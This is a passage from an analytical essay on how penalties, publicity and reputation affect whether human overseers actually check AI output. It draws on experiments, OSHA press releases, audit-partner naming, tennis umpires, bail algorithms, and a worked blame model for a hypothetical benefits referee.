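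Shaw and Nave always gave the money and the feedback together, so their results can't show which of the two caused the effect. Feedback alone could have taught participants that this chatbot was often wrong. An employer who introduces a penalty without giving overseers feedback would be using only half of this treatment. Participants also earned rewards for right answers but lost nothing for wrong ones, though missing a 20-cent reward is equivalent to paying a 20-cent fine for someone who weighs gains and losses equally.

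Time pressure can undo gains of this size. In Study 2 of the same paper, a limit of 30 seconds per question cut accuracy with the chatbot from 52% to 39%, partly because unanswered questions counted as wrong. Money and feedback raised accuracy from 50% to 63% in Study 3. Still, an employer that threatens overseers with a penalty and also raises their quota could easily see no net gain in accuracy.

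### Paying people to work alone

An employer might try to reward independence directly. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a model of why people defer to AI. Solving a task alone costs effort worth λ, a correct answer earns γ and a wrong one costs β. A rational person works alone only if their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than

λ / (γ + β).

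If effort is worth 2 cents, and people gain 10 cents for a right answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one, as in Marcoccia's experiments, they should defer to the AI until they are 10 percentage points more accurate than it is. Raising the stakes to $1 each way shrinks this margin to 1 point. In theory, then, higher stakes bring people close to relying on the AI exactly when it is more accurate than they are.

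Holstein and colleagues tested two versions of a bonus for working alone in an experiment with 180 participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. In the group without a bonus, every correct answer earned 6 pence. In the fixed-bonus group, a correct answer earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if the person had chosen to solve the image. In the third group, the extra payment was 6 pence but applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence.

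Suppose someone has a 60% chance of classifying an image correctly and values the effort at half a penny. Under the fixed bonus, solving the image themselves brings 0.6 × 6 − 0.5 = 3.1 pence on average. Accepting the AI's answer brings at most 3 pence, so this person has an incentive to ignore the AI even if it is certain to be right.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Bonus when AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
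| Accepted AI's answer where AI does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted AI's answer where people do better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accuracy where AI does better | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 50% | 48% | 57% |

People without a bonus were already fairly selective about accepting the AI's advice, probably because they could see its confidence. They accepted it 51 percentage points more often where the AI was better than where it was worse. Both bonuses reduced this gap, to 15 points under the fixed bonus and 39 under the targeted one.

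Accuracy still rose on images where the AI does better, apparently because some people chose to solve an image themselves and then copied the AI's answer, which they had just seen. With the fixed bonus, participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of this must be honest agreement, since a correct solution will match a correct AI answer. But participants also told the researchers that they had copied answers for the money. Employers who pay overseers for each override or completed review form should expect the same behavior.

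The targeted bonus produced the best accuracy on images where people do better than the AI, but its overall benefit is doubtful. Average accuracy was 65.3% with the targeted bonus, 64.3% with no bonus and 63.2% with the fixed bonus. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, using a method that gives more weight to participants with more consistent results. But the differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with groups of 60 people an ordinary comparison could not distinguish them from chance. People with the targeted bonus also reported more mental effort and finished fewer images, 23.6 on average against 25.4 with no bonus, so they got no more images right in total.

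These results probably differ from Shaw and Nave's because the researchers paid people for different things. Shaw and Nave rewarded correct answers, whether or not they agreed with the chatbot, and told people which answers were correct. Holstein and colleagues rewarded people for choosing to work alone. Holding people accountable for accuracy therefore looks more promising than holding them accountable for scepticism, which also fits the cockpit experiment of 2000. But the two recent experiments differ in many other ways, including the task and how well people could judge the AI's reliability.

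### Small stakes, short tasks and online participants

The laboratory stakes were not especially small relative to the effort involved, even though ten cents sounds too small to matter to a professional. Holstein's participants spent about 12 seconds on an image, so a 6-pence bonus was equivalent to £18 an hour. In the Nevada example, careful reading lowered a referee's expected penalty by $2.50 for ten to thirty minutes' work, or $5 to $15 an hour. The laboratory incentives may therefore be stronger than a rarely enforced fine. But Marcoccia and colleagues say that larger or reputational stakes might have more effect, and nothing in these experiments resembles the loss of a job or a licence.

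The stakes in the laboratory were also certain. Marcoccia and colleagues charged 10 cents for every wrong answer, whereas an overseer who misses an error usually faces no penalty. None of these experiments varied the chance of a check and the size of the penalty separately, so they can't show whether certainty or severity matters more when people review AI output. Nagin and Pogarsky varied both in their quiz experiment and found that only certainty had a detectable effect, but their participants were deciding whether to cheat and had no AI to advise them. Marcoccia's task would be easy to adapt to test this. One group could lose 10 cents for every wrong answer, and another could lose $1 for each wrong answer in a randomly chosen tenth of the questions, which would keep the expected penalty the same.

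Most of the tasks took minutes, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. People told that someone will ask them questions may remember this through six film questions but forget it by their six-hundredth draft. A five-minute experiment is also too short to show reliance on AI building up. Spatola describes research in which systems that gave people direct answers were associated with growing reliance over time, after which people had difficulty spotting even obvious errors.

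Mistakes were also far more common in these experiments than they will be for most overseers. The film advice was nearly always wrong, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who see an error on every other question soon have reason to be suspicious, especially if they get immediate feedback. The cockpit aid, wrong or silent on 12 of 100 events, came closer to the one-in-ten error rate that Nevada's contract allows. At lower error rates, the prevalence effect would probably make errors harder to catch, and money might help less.

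The recent experiments recruited participants mainly through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They had no professional reputation at risk, no training in the task and no continuing relationship with the person who paid them, so they are a reasonable stand-in for temporary workers who approve AI output from home. The experiment with airline pilots is more relevant to doctors, judges and pilots, and it found no significant effect of imposed accountability.

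## Public exposure of firms that break rules

The participants in the laboratory experiments could lose only a few cents, and their reputations were not at stake. Companies can lose much more, because customers, workers and investors may react to bad news about them. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began using the threat of bad publicity against employers who endangered their workers. When an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions), officials were supposed to send local newspapers and trade publications a press release that named the employer and described the violations. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming".

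### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

OSHA was more likely to issue a press release about a factory fined $41,000 than about one fined $39,000, because only the larger fine was above its cutoff for publicity. The two factories were probably about equally dangerous, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) studied the effect of publicity by comparing what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry near each kind of factory. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain their penalties down to just below it.

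Officials followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. According to Johnson's online appendix, inspections within 5 kilometres of an employer just above the cutoff found 0.40 fewer violations than inspections near an employer just below it. The extra press releases, about one for every four employers, must account for that whole difference, so each release reduced violations by 0.40 / 0.24, or about 1.7 per inspection. This is a 73% reduction from the average of 2.3 without a release.

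That figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a reduction of about a fifth to the elimination of all violations. The effect was smaller over longer distances, with a reduction of about 36% within 10 kilometres and 30% within 50. It was still visible in the third year after the penalty. In Johnson's 2017 draft, serious accidents fell as well as violations, but workplaces in other industries did not improve at any distance.

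Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson told Safety+Health that, in *Regulation by Shaming*, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometres over the three years after a press release. Inspectors find about 30% fewer violations after a release, whereas a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. With these rounded figures, 311 × 0.30 / 0.48 is 194, close to the published 210. The margin of error on the 30% alone gives a range of about 50 to 340 inspections.

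Press releases can't replace inspections, though, because each one reported the result of an inspection. Only about 1% of inspections led to a penalty above the cutoff for a release. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before Michaels, told Insurance Journal that an employer with many small violations would never appear in a release. He also doubted that the effect reached as far as Johnson estimated. The Trump administration ended the policy in 2017, according to the magazine's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

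### Fear of workers or fear of inspectors

Other employers may have improved because they feared the publicity, or because the press release reminded them that OSHA inspects and fines people. Johnson favours fear of publicity as the explanation and thinks employers worried mainly about how their workers would react. Workers who learn that a job is dangerous can quit, demand higher pay or insist on repairs, and these responses are more effective where unions are strong. Within 10 kilometres, a press release reduced violations by about 75% in counties with many unionised workplaces and had no effect in counties with few. Non-union employers in the strongly unionised areas also improved, perhaps to keep their own workers from organising.

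Customers may also have mattered. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about the manufacturer's safety violations. Company lawyers also told the former head of OSHA that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

Johnson tested the second explanation, that employers were learning what OSHA punishes, by checking whether they mainly fixed the faults that the press release described. Violations of those rules and violations of all other rules each fell by 0.22 per inspection. But the rules in the press release had fewer violations to begin with, so their proportional fall was larger, about 25% compared with 15%. Employers may therefore also have learned something about enforcement.

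Later research shows that press releases also made detection more likely. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used the same cutoff and more than a million tips to OSHA. After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, and inspections by about 14%. Tips rose mainly in states with high union membership, where workers have less to fear from retaliation. The employers Johnson studied may therefore have feared that their workers would call the inspectors, as well as quit or ask for more money.

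Tips alone probably don't explain Johnson's result. The increase in tips disappeared after about six months, while the improvement in compliance lasted for three years. The 554 press releases in Heese and Leonelli's sample also led to about 172 extra inspections, fewer than one for every three releases. But Johnson's design can't measure how much of the improvement came from reputation, because every press release announced a large fine along with the employer's name.

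A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes a comparison that better separates the effect of publicity from the effect of being reviewed. Regulators reviewed companies' financial filings, and only some of the reviews became public. After public reviews, companies reported fewer discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better, and were less likely to need to correct their filings later. Both groups had been reviewed, so learning that regulators look at filings can't by itself explain the difference.

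### What a fine does to a share price

Share prices give a direct estimate of how much exposure costs a company. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties that British financial regulators announced between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished investigating, then published the misconduct and the penalty together, and shareholders rarely sued. Investors therefore learned almost everything on one day, whereas in the United States news of an investigation usually comes out over months or years and is followed by lawsuits.

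Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements and kept 40 that concerned listed companies and had no leaks, uncertain compensation or other confusing news. For each company, they compared the change in share price over three days around the announcement with the change predicted from the market's movement. They subtracted the fine and any compensation from the unexplained fall in the company's value, and treated the rest as the reputational loss.

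| Cases | Change in company's value | Fine | Compensation | Change left after payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |
| Customers or investors harmed (26) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Third parties harmed (14) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | +0.43% |

In the average case, a company worth £1 billion lost £16.8 million in value, of which £2.7 million was the fine and compensation. The remaining £14.1 million, the reputational loss, is roughly nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. The ratio is high partly because the fines were so small. In half the cases, the total payment was no more than about 0.01% of the company's value. Larger payments did not go with larger reputational losses, so doubling a fine would probably not double the reputational loss.

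Armour and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to who can retaliate. A bank that sells customers unsuitable mortgage products may lose future customers or have to offer them better terms, but one that fails to check for money laundering harms people who have no business with it to withdraw. The gain in the third-party cases was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

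The companies might also have lost value because they had to stop a profitable abuse. To check this, the researchers compared abuses that clearly raised profits, such as misleading advertisements, with failures that did not, such as poor protection of customers' data. They found no difference in reputational loss, though with only 26 cases they could easily have missed one.

The third-party result also rests on only 14 cases. Half of them were failures to report transactions properly, which investors may have seen as paperwork. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how serious the misconduct looked, not just whom it harmed. When the researchers put back most of the cases they had excluded, the average fall in value for all companies shrank to 0.92% and was no longer statistically significant on one of their two tests.

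A fall in the share price also doesn't prove that a company behaved better afterwards. Deutsche Bank, UBS, HSBC and AXA, or their subsidiaries, each appear twice among the 40 cases. These repeats don't show that the first announcement had no effect, because the second offence was usually of a different kind and large banks have many departments that can break rules. But shareholders bear the loss when the share price falls, and a manager or reviewer may never notice it.

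### Naming the auditor who led the work

Publicity can also attach a failure to one person. Since 31 January 2017, US accounting firms have had to disclose which partner led each audit of a listed company. The regulator hoped that partners would take more care if investors could see their record. Accounting firms replied that partners already answered to their own firm and to the regulator. (The next section covers exposure of other individual decision makers, such as judges.)

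*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audits were better and more expensive in the first year of the rule. But *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the change with trends at companies that the rule did not newly affect, including some that had already named their partners at shareholder meetings. It found no significant difference on eight of nine measures of quality. The improvement in a simple before-and-after comparison may therefore have had causes other than the rule.

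The rule also required only a weak form of naming. The partner's name goes on a separate form that the firm can file weeks after the audit report, whereas British partners sign the report itself. Cunningham and colleagues looked only at the first five months, when investors had little track record by which to judge partners. *When and How is Audit Partner Identity Informative?* (2025) found that a partner's identity helped explain analysts' forecasts only once the partner had audited listed companies for at least three years.

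Investors did eventually use the audit partners' names. When a company had to correct its accounts, the share prices of its audit partner's other clients fell by 0.86 percentage points relative to other companies that the news affected, according to Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). This result again measures a cost rather than an improvement in audits.

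Arguello (2025), in *Which Engagement Partner Pays the Price for Misstatements?*, found that after a correction, audit partners lost work overall whether or not they had audited the faulty accounts. A partner who expects to be blamed for a colleague's error gains less from being careful. In Basu and Shekhar's (2019) theoretical model, naming partners can weaken their incentive to monitor one another, and this can outweigh the benefit of greater individual care. If Nevada published each referee's error rate, referees might read their own drafts more carefully but stop warning colleagues about a fault in the tool.

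### Organisations that use AI

Researchers have already named AI companies publicly. The Gender Shades audit reported that facial-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. According to a summary of Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies released updates within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini report that Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did worse in the follow-up, with error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group.

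OSHA's press releases seem to have improved workplaces they didn't name, but Amazon and Kairos apparently did not catch up with the competitors that the first audit of facial-analysis products had embarrassed. That audit had not tested Amazon or Kairos, so they may have improved from an even worse position. The named companies also only had to improve a product, which outsiders can test. The diligence of human overseers is harder to verify because outsiders can't see whether an overseer read a file.

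None of this research tested publicity about careless human review, so its lesson for organisations that use AI is an inference. Publicity should work best where people harmed by a missed error can take their business or labour elsewhere. A private clinic whose radiologists approve AI readings without reviewing them could lose patients. But someone wrongly denied unemployment benefits by Nevada can't apply to a competing office, and a criminal defendant can't choose another court. A rejected job applicant has no business to withdraw, so an employer would suffer mainly if the publicity put off people it wanted to hire.

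Benefit claimants and defendants can't go elsewhere, but someone else may act on their behalf. Starbucks dropped its supplier over harm to the supplier's workers, and a state agency could likewise drop an AI vendor after a scandal. Voters can also punish officials. In Java, the threat of a public audit reduced missing spending most where the village head would soon face re-election. But these groups are often unpopular, and an elected official may lose few votes over wrongful refusals. Regulators therefore have more reason to use fines, compensation or independent audits where AI makes decisions about people who can't go elsewhere.

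Publicity also gives organisations a reason to hide failures or avoid finding them. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* presents evidence of strategic shutdowns of pollution monitors, which can't record violations while they are off. Similarly, an employer that plants errors to test its overseers creates a record of the errors they miss, and may stop testing if a newspaper could report a low score. OSHA could publicise violations because its own inspectors found them.

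Employees can make such failures harder to hide by reporting them. Heese and Leonelli found that tips rose mainly after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and only when news outlets covered the release. Overseers know whether their quotas leave time to read the drafts. But an overseer who reports an impossible quota may have to admit to signing drafts unread, so regulators who want such tips would need to protect the overseer from punishment for those signatures.

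## Natural and field experiments on decision makers' reputations

Most people mind looking careless or incompetent, whereas an overseer may never notice when bad publicity lowers an employer's share price. Researchers have studied tennis umpires whose mistakes appeared on a stadium screen, judges who could point to an algorithm's recommendation, and online workers whose evaluator could see how often they took an AI's advice. Concern for reputation seems to have changed their decisions, but there is little sign that it made them check more carefully.

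### Umpires corrected in public

In professional tennis, umpires around the court call balls in or out. In March 2006 one tournament began letting players challenge these calls, and many others followed that year. After a challenge, a camera system called Hawk-Eye shows on the stadium screen where the ball landed, so the crowd sees whether the umpires were wrong. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only when the umpires were right.

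Here a machine checks people, which is the reverse of AI oversight, so the umpires' behaviour can show how public correction changes people's choices but not how people check machines. Umpires are unusually easy to study because Hawk-Eye measures where every ball lands, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, whether or not anyone challenges the call. It had also recorded matches at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) compared 109 matches from seven such tournaments with 589 matches from 28 tournaments that allowed challenges. They used the records of successful challenges to work out the umpires' original calls.

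Umpires called more close balls in once players could challenge calls. Among balls up to 20 mm outside the line (less than a third of a ball's width), the share that umpires wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. On its own, the first change narrowly misses statistical significance and the second falls well short. But the contrast between the closest balls outside the line and those up to 40 mm inside it is significant.

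When umpires wrongly call a ball in, Hawk-Eye's correction usually settles who won the point. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire must judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and then award the point or order a replay. At least one player may well object to that decision.

For balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so umpires were not simply avoiding the mistake most likely to come to light. If those rates also hold for the very closest balls, an umpire with no idea whether a ball was in or out should prefer "in" only if a reversed "out" call is more than about 1.6 times as unpleasant as a reversed "in" call. These umpires seem to have accepted a higher chance of being corrected to avoid a more awkward correction, whereas most crime research finds that the certainty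 of punishment matters more than its severity.

Wrong "in" calls rose by, if anything, more than wrong "out" calls fell. This is evidence against a more innocent explanation, that Hawk-Eye taught umpires they were calling too many balls out, because correcting that bias should have reduced mistakes on the closest balls overall. Umpires may have had the bias, since before players could challenge, they called "in" only 43% of balls within 20 mm of the line.

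Umpires also adjusted during matches, calling more of the later close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call and more of them out after it reversed an "in" call. Each reversed "out" call had an effect 8.9 percentage points larger than each reversed "in" call. Almog and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of American baseball, which has introduced a similar challenge system. The studies found that umpires' close calls shifted within games.

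When a machine corrects people's mistakes in public, they might become careless because the machine will catch the mistakes, or more careful because the crowd will see them. Almog and colleagues found no evidence of carelessness among tennis umpires. With machine correction, the error rate for balls landing within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points from about 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate fell by 2.3 points on shots other than serves, which is borderline significant, and did not change on serves, which travel nearly twice as fast. For serves within 20 mm of the line, it rose by 7.3 points. Umpires may have tried harder on every shot but improved only when they had time to see the ball properly.

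An employer who judges a checking system by total errors could miss this kind of change. Almog and colleagues calculate that an organisation that assumed umpires would keep making the same calls as before would underestimate the value of Hawk-Eye if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. It would overestimate that value if a wrong "in" call were more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call.

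Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and almost all the matches without challenges came earlier. When the researchers compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the combined shift shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also could not follow individual umpires. An official who had helped introduce Hawk-Eye told them that umpires' training and instructions had not changed, which removes one rival explanation. Hawk-Eye is also almost never wrong about where a ball landed, whereas a referee corrected by a less reliable program could blame the program.

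### Judges with a recommendation to point to

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that people can see the judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime or misses court. They can't see it when the judge sets bail that a harmless defendant can't pay, because nobody learns that the defendant would have behaved.

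Before June 2011, Kentucky judges deciding bail could get an algorithm's prediction of a defendant's risk. Court staff added up points for matters such as past convictions and missed court dates, then told the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. That month, a new state law added a recommendation not to require money from defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Because the risk calculation stayed the same, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

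The data covered about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail, initially 31%, rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. This increase overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before.

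Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below it were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The recommendation contributed at most the 6.2-point increase. Albright estimated that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law, which implies that the recommendation contributed at least 4.6 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff avoided money bail, so the recommendation made lenient decisions about 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the cutoff.

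Albright explains the change as a reduction in blame. Suppose setting bail damages the judge's reputation by an expected 0.5 units, and a release that ends in misconduct damages it by 5 units. A judge who cares only about reputation will then release defendants whose chance of misconduct is below 10%. If the judge can say that the legislature recommended the release, and this halves the blame, the limit rises to 20%, so the judge releases more defendants without having learned anything new about them.

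The best evidence that the algorithm's recommendation did something other than inform judges comes from people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed an algorithm to see that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright did not measure whether the recommendations protected judges from blame. Judges may instead have followed them out of respect for the legislature's wishes, or because doing so saved them from giving a reason. In the 2024 abstract, Albright attributed the effect to the "reputational cover" that recommendations gave judges. In the newest abstract, Albright keeps the estimate of 30% to 40% but says only that the results are consistent with recommendations changing the cost of certain decisions.

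The effect also seems to have faded. The Intercept (2020), citing work by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reports that more than half of the initial rise in releases without bail had disappeared by early 2016. If recommendations reduce the blame judges face, it isn't obvious why that protection would wear off, unless judges found it weaker than they had hoped. But Kentucky stopped using this version of the risk score in mid-2013, so the later figures may partly reflect a different tool.

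Many judges had never followed the recommendation in the first place. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who left jail before trial rose from 63% to 67%, when following every recommendation would have raised it by 37 points. (The rise is smaller than Albright's because some defendants had previously paid bail and gone home.)

If following a recommendation reduces blame, rejecting one may increase it. Albright recounts that a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail didn't match the defendant's risk assessment. An overseer who wrongly overrides an AI could likewise have to explain both the bad outcome and the override.

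Elections increase the consequences judges face for visible mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who had an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. Their sample, described in the paper's appendix, contains 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detaining a fifth of defendants, but judges released two-thirds of that group.

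Shortly before the election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. The researchers conclude that public scrutiny, at least through competitive partisan elections, won't lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

The misconduct result is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the election led judges to detain 10 more of every 100 defendants whom the algorithm flagged, or 2 of every 100 defendants overall. Even if half of them would otherwise have been rearrested or missed court, total misconduct would have fallen by only 1 percentage point, which would be hard to detect with 17 judges. The return to normal after the election is stronger evidence, because a judge who had looked harder at these cases and decided that the algorithm was right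 would have had no reason to stop agreeing with it.

More agreement could still have improved decisions by accident. Another paper by the same researchers, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. But the judges facing election may not have been deferring to the algorithm. They may have become harsher in the cases that looked most dangerous, because detaining a defendant removes the risk that someone they released will commit a crime.

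### Workers whose evaluator can see them agree

Concern for reputation can also make people use AI less. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through the job site Upwork to identify the objects in 50 blurred images for $10. After each answer, an AI gave its own, and workers who had answered differently could keep their answer or switch. The workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time. An HR specialist would then score everyone, and 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay.

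Some workers learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers read that the specialist's sole task was to predict who would be most accurate at the same job with the same AI.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% of images | 26.2% |
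| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose switching was visible gave up accuracy to look less dependent on the AI, even though the specialist could also see their accuracy. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answer, but it was no more accurate. After seeing the AI's answer, they spent no more time than the other workers and were no better at telling when it was wrong. To test whether they were choosing which advice to reject any better than chance, Almog simulated cancelling 14% of switches at random among the workers whose switching was hidden. Those workers' average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by workers whose switching was visible. The workers whose switching was visible therefore did about as well as if they had rejected the extra advice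 at random.

They were probably right to expect a penalty. Almog later asked 93 returning workers to score 20 profiles of other people who had done the job. The raters earned more if the people they ranked highly were accurate, so they had no financial reason to dislike AI use itself. Still, each extra percentage point of switching reduced a score by 0.36 points, while each extra point of accuracy raised it by about 1. Three more switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one more wrong answer did.

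A penalty of that size could greatly change behaviour. In Almog's model, a worker who wants only to be accurate switches whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's 85%. If evaluators subtract 0.36 points for each point of switching, the worker should switch only when their confidence is below 0.85 − 0.36, or 49%. Someone who is 60% sure would then keep their own answer, which is wrong 40% of the time, even though the AI's is wrong only 15% of the time. The workers reacted less strongly, switching in 56% of cases instead of 64% when their answer differed from the AI's.

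The workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they each chose one compliment for their public Upwork profile. Of those whose switching was visible, 26% chose a line about confidence in their own judgement, compared with 12% of those whose switching was hidden. The visible group had just read that their profile would also show whether they used AI more than average. Half of the visible group also read that the specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork, but this made no difference to how often they switched.

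The earlier research on accountability found that people reason best when they don't know what their audience wants. These workers had been told that the audience wanted accuracy, but they apparently doubted that was all it wanted. Overseers may similarly doubt an employer who says that only correct decisions count if managers can also see a chart of how often each overseer agrees with the AI.

The AI in this experiment was more accurate than every worker, so relying on it less was bound to reduce accuracy. With a worse AI, the same pressure might have helped. The workers also had only the image to consult, so the experiment can't show whether a visible record of agreement would make a Nevada referee open the case file. It does suggest that a referee might meet such a target by rejecting a few drafts at random.

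### When approval becomes the safe choice

The umpires avoided the call that was hardest to put right, the judges avoided releases they could not defend, and the online workers avoided looking as if they had no judgement of their own. All of them had to choose between two possible mistakes, or between a mistake and a bad impression, and they moved away from the one that would harm them more. This can lead someone to follow the machine or to depart from it, depending on what observers see. Disagreeing is risky when observers know what the machine recommended and otherwise see only outcomes, but agreeing becomes risky when they see a count of agreements.

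People who are less sure of their judgement may make the safe choice most often. Almog and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which the less skilled were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients, because missing a real case is the more serious mistake. In tennis, the shift towards calling balls in appeared mainly in the early rounds, where tournaments use a wider range of umpires, although the researchers did not formally test that difference.

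An invented example shows how this affects the decision to check. A Nevada referee receives 100 drafts, of which 10 are wrong. If the referee reads carefully, 10 drafts look suspicious, and 6 of those are wrong. The referee can't tell alone which suspicions are right, and has to approve or reject each draft. Approving a wrong draft brings $100 worth of blame on average, allowing for the chance that nobody notices. The table shows how the total blame, not counting effort, varies with the blame for rejecting a correct draft.

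| Blame for rejecting a correct draft | Sign all unread | Read, and reject suspicious drafts | Reject all unread | Safest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1,000 | $408 | $180 | Reject all |
| $50 | $1,000 | $600 | $4,500 | Read |
| $100 | $1,000 | $800 | $9,000 | Read |
| $150 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $13,500 | Read or sign all |
| $300 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $27,000 | Sign all |

Approval becomes the safe choice when rejecting a correct draft brings more than $150 of blame. A suspicious draft is wrong 6 times in 10, so approving it costs 0.6 × $100 = $60 on average. Rejecting it costs 0.4 times the blame for a wrongful rejection, which exceeds $60 once that blame is above $150. More generally, if a draft has a probability *p* of being wrong, approving it is safer whenever

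blame for rejecting a correct draft / blame for approving a wrong one > *p* / (1 − *p*).

At $300, the ratio is 3, and a referee who cares only about blame will approve any draft that is less than 75% likely to be wrong. Since careful reading never makes this referee more than 60% sure of an error, it can't change the decision, and there is no reason to read. (Later experiments with mock jurors ask whether people really do blame those who reject an AI more than those who follow it.)

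An employer could try to restore the incentive by raising the penalty for approving bad drafts. If a wrongful rejection brought $300 of blame, raising the penalty from $100 to $200 would achieve nothing, because approving a suspicious draft would still be at least as safe for the referee as rejecting it. Above $200, the referee would start to act on suspicions. But if the penalty rose above about $6,450, the referee would be safest rejecting every draft unread.

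The total amount of blame matters, as well as how it is split between the two mistakes. If each mistake costs the referee $100, reading saves $200 over 100 drafts, or $2 per draft. At $40 an hour, that pays for three minutes of reading, but a proper review takes ten to thirty. If each mistake costs $1,000, reading saves $20 per draft, just enough to pay for a thirty-minute review.

A better AI makes approval even safer. Suppose it errs in one draft in 100, and the referee suspects the same share of wrong drafts and the same share of good ones as before. About 12% of the drafts the referee suspects are then wrong. If approving a wrong draft still costs $100, the referee will approve every suspected draft unless rejecting a good one costs less than about $14.

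This problem disappears when the overseer can prove the AI wrong. A referee who finds that a draft ruling cites a repealed law can reject it without fear, because anyone can look up the law. But if the draft misjudges whether a witness was credible, the referee can offer only an opinion that it is wrong, and may prefer to let the ruling stand.

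## Court sanctions for unchecked AI citations, and a prosecuted safety driver

If penalties can make anyone check AI output, they should work on lawyers who cite court cases. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes to find out whether an AI program invented it. Nobody will blame the lawyer for deleting an invented case, so lawyers have little reason to fear wrongly overruling the AI, a fear that might lead a Nevada referee to sign a doubtful draft. Lawyers also sign what they file, can lose their licences, and face opponents who gain from exposing their mistakes. Courts have penalised lawyers for unchecked AI citations since 2023, and no other profession has a comparable public record of such penalties.

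### From a $5,000 fine to suspension

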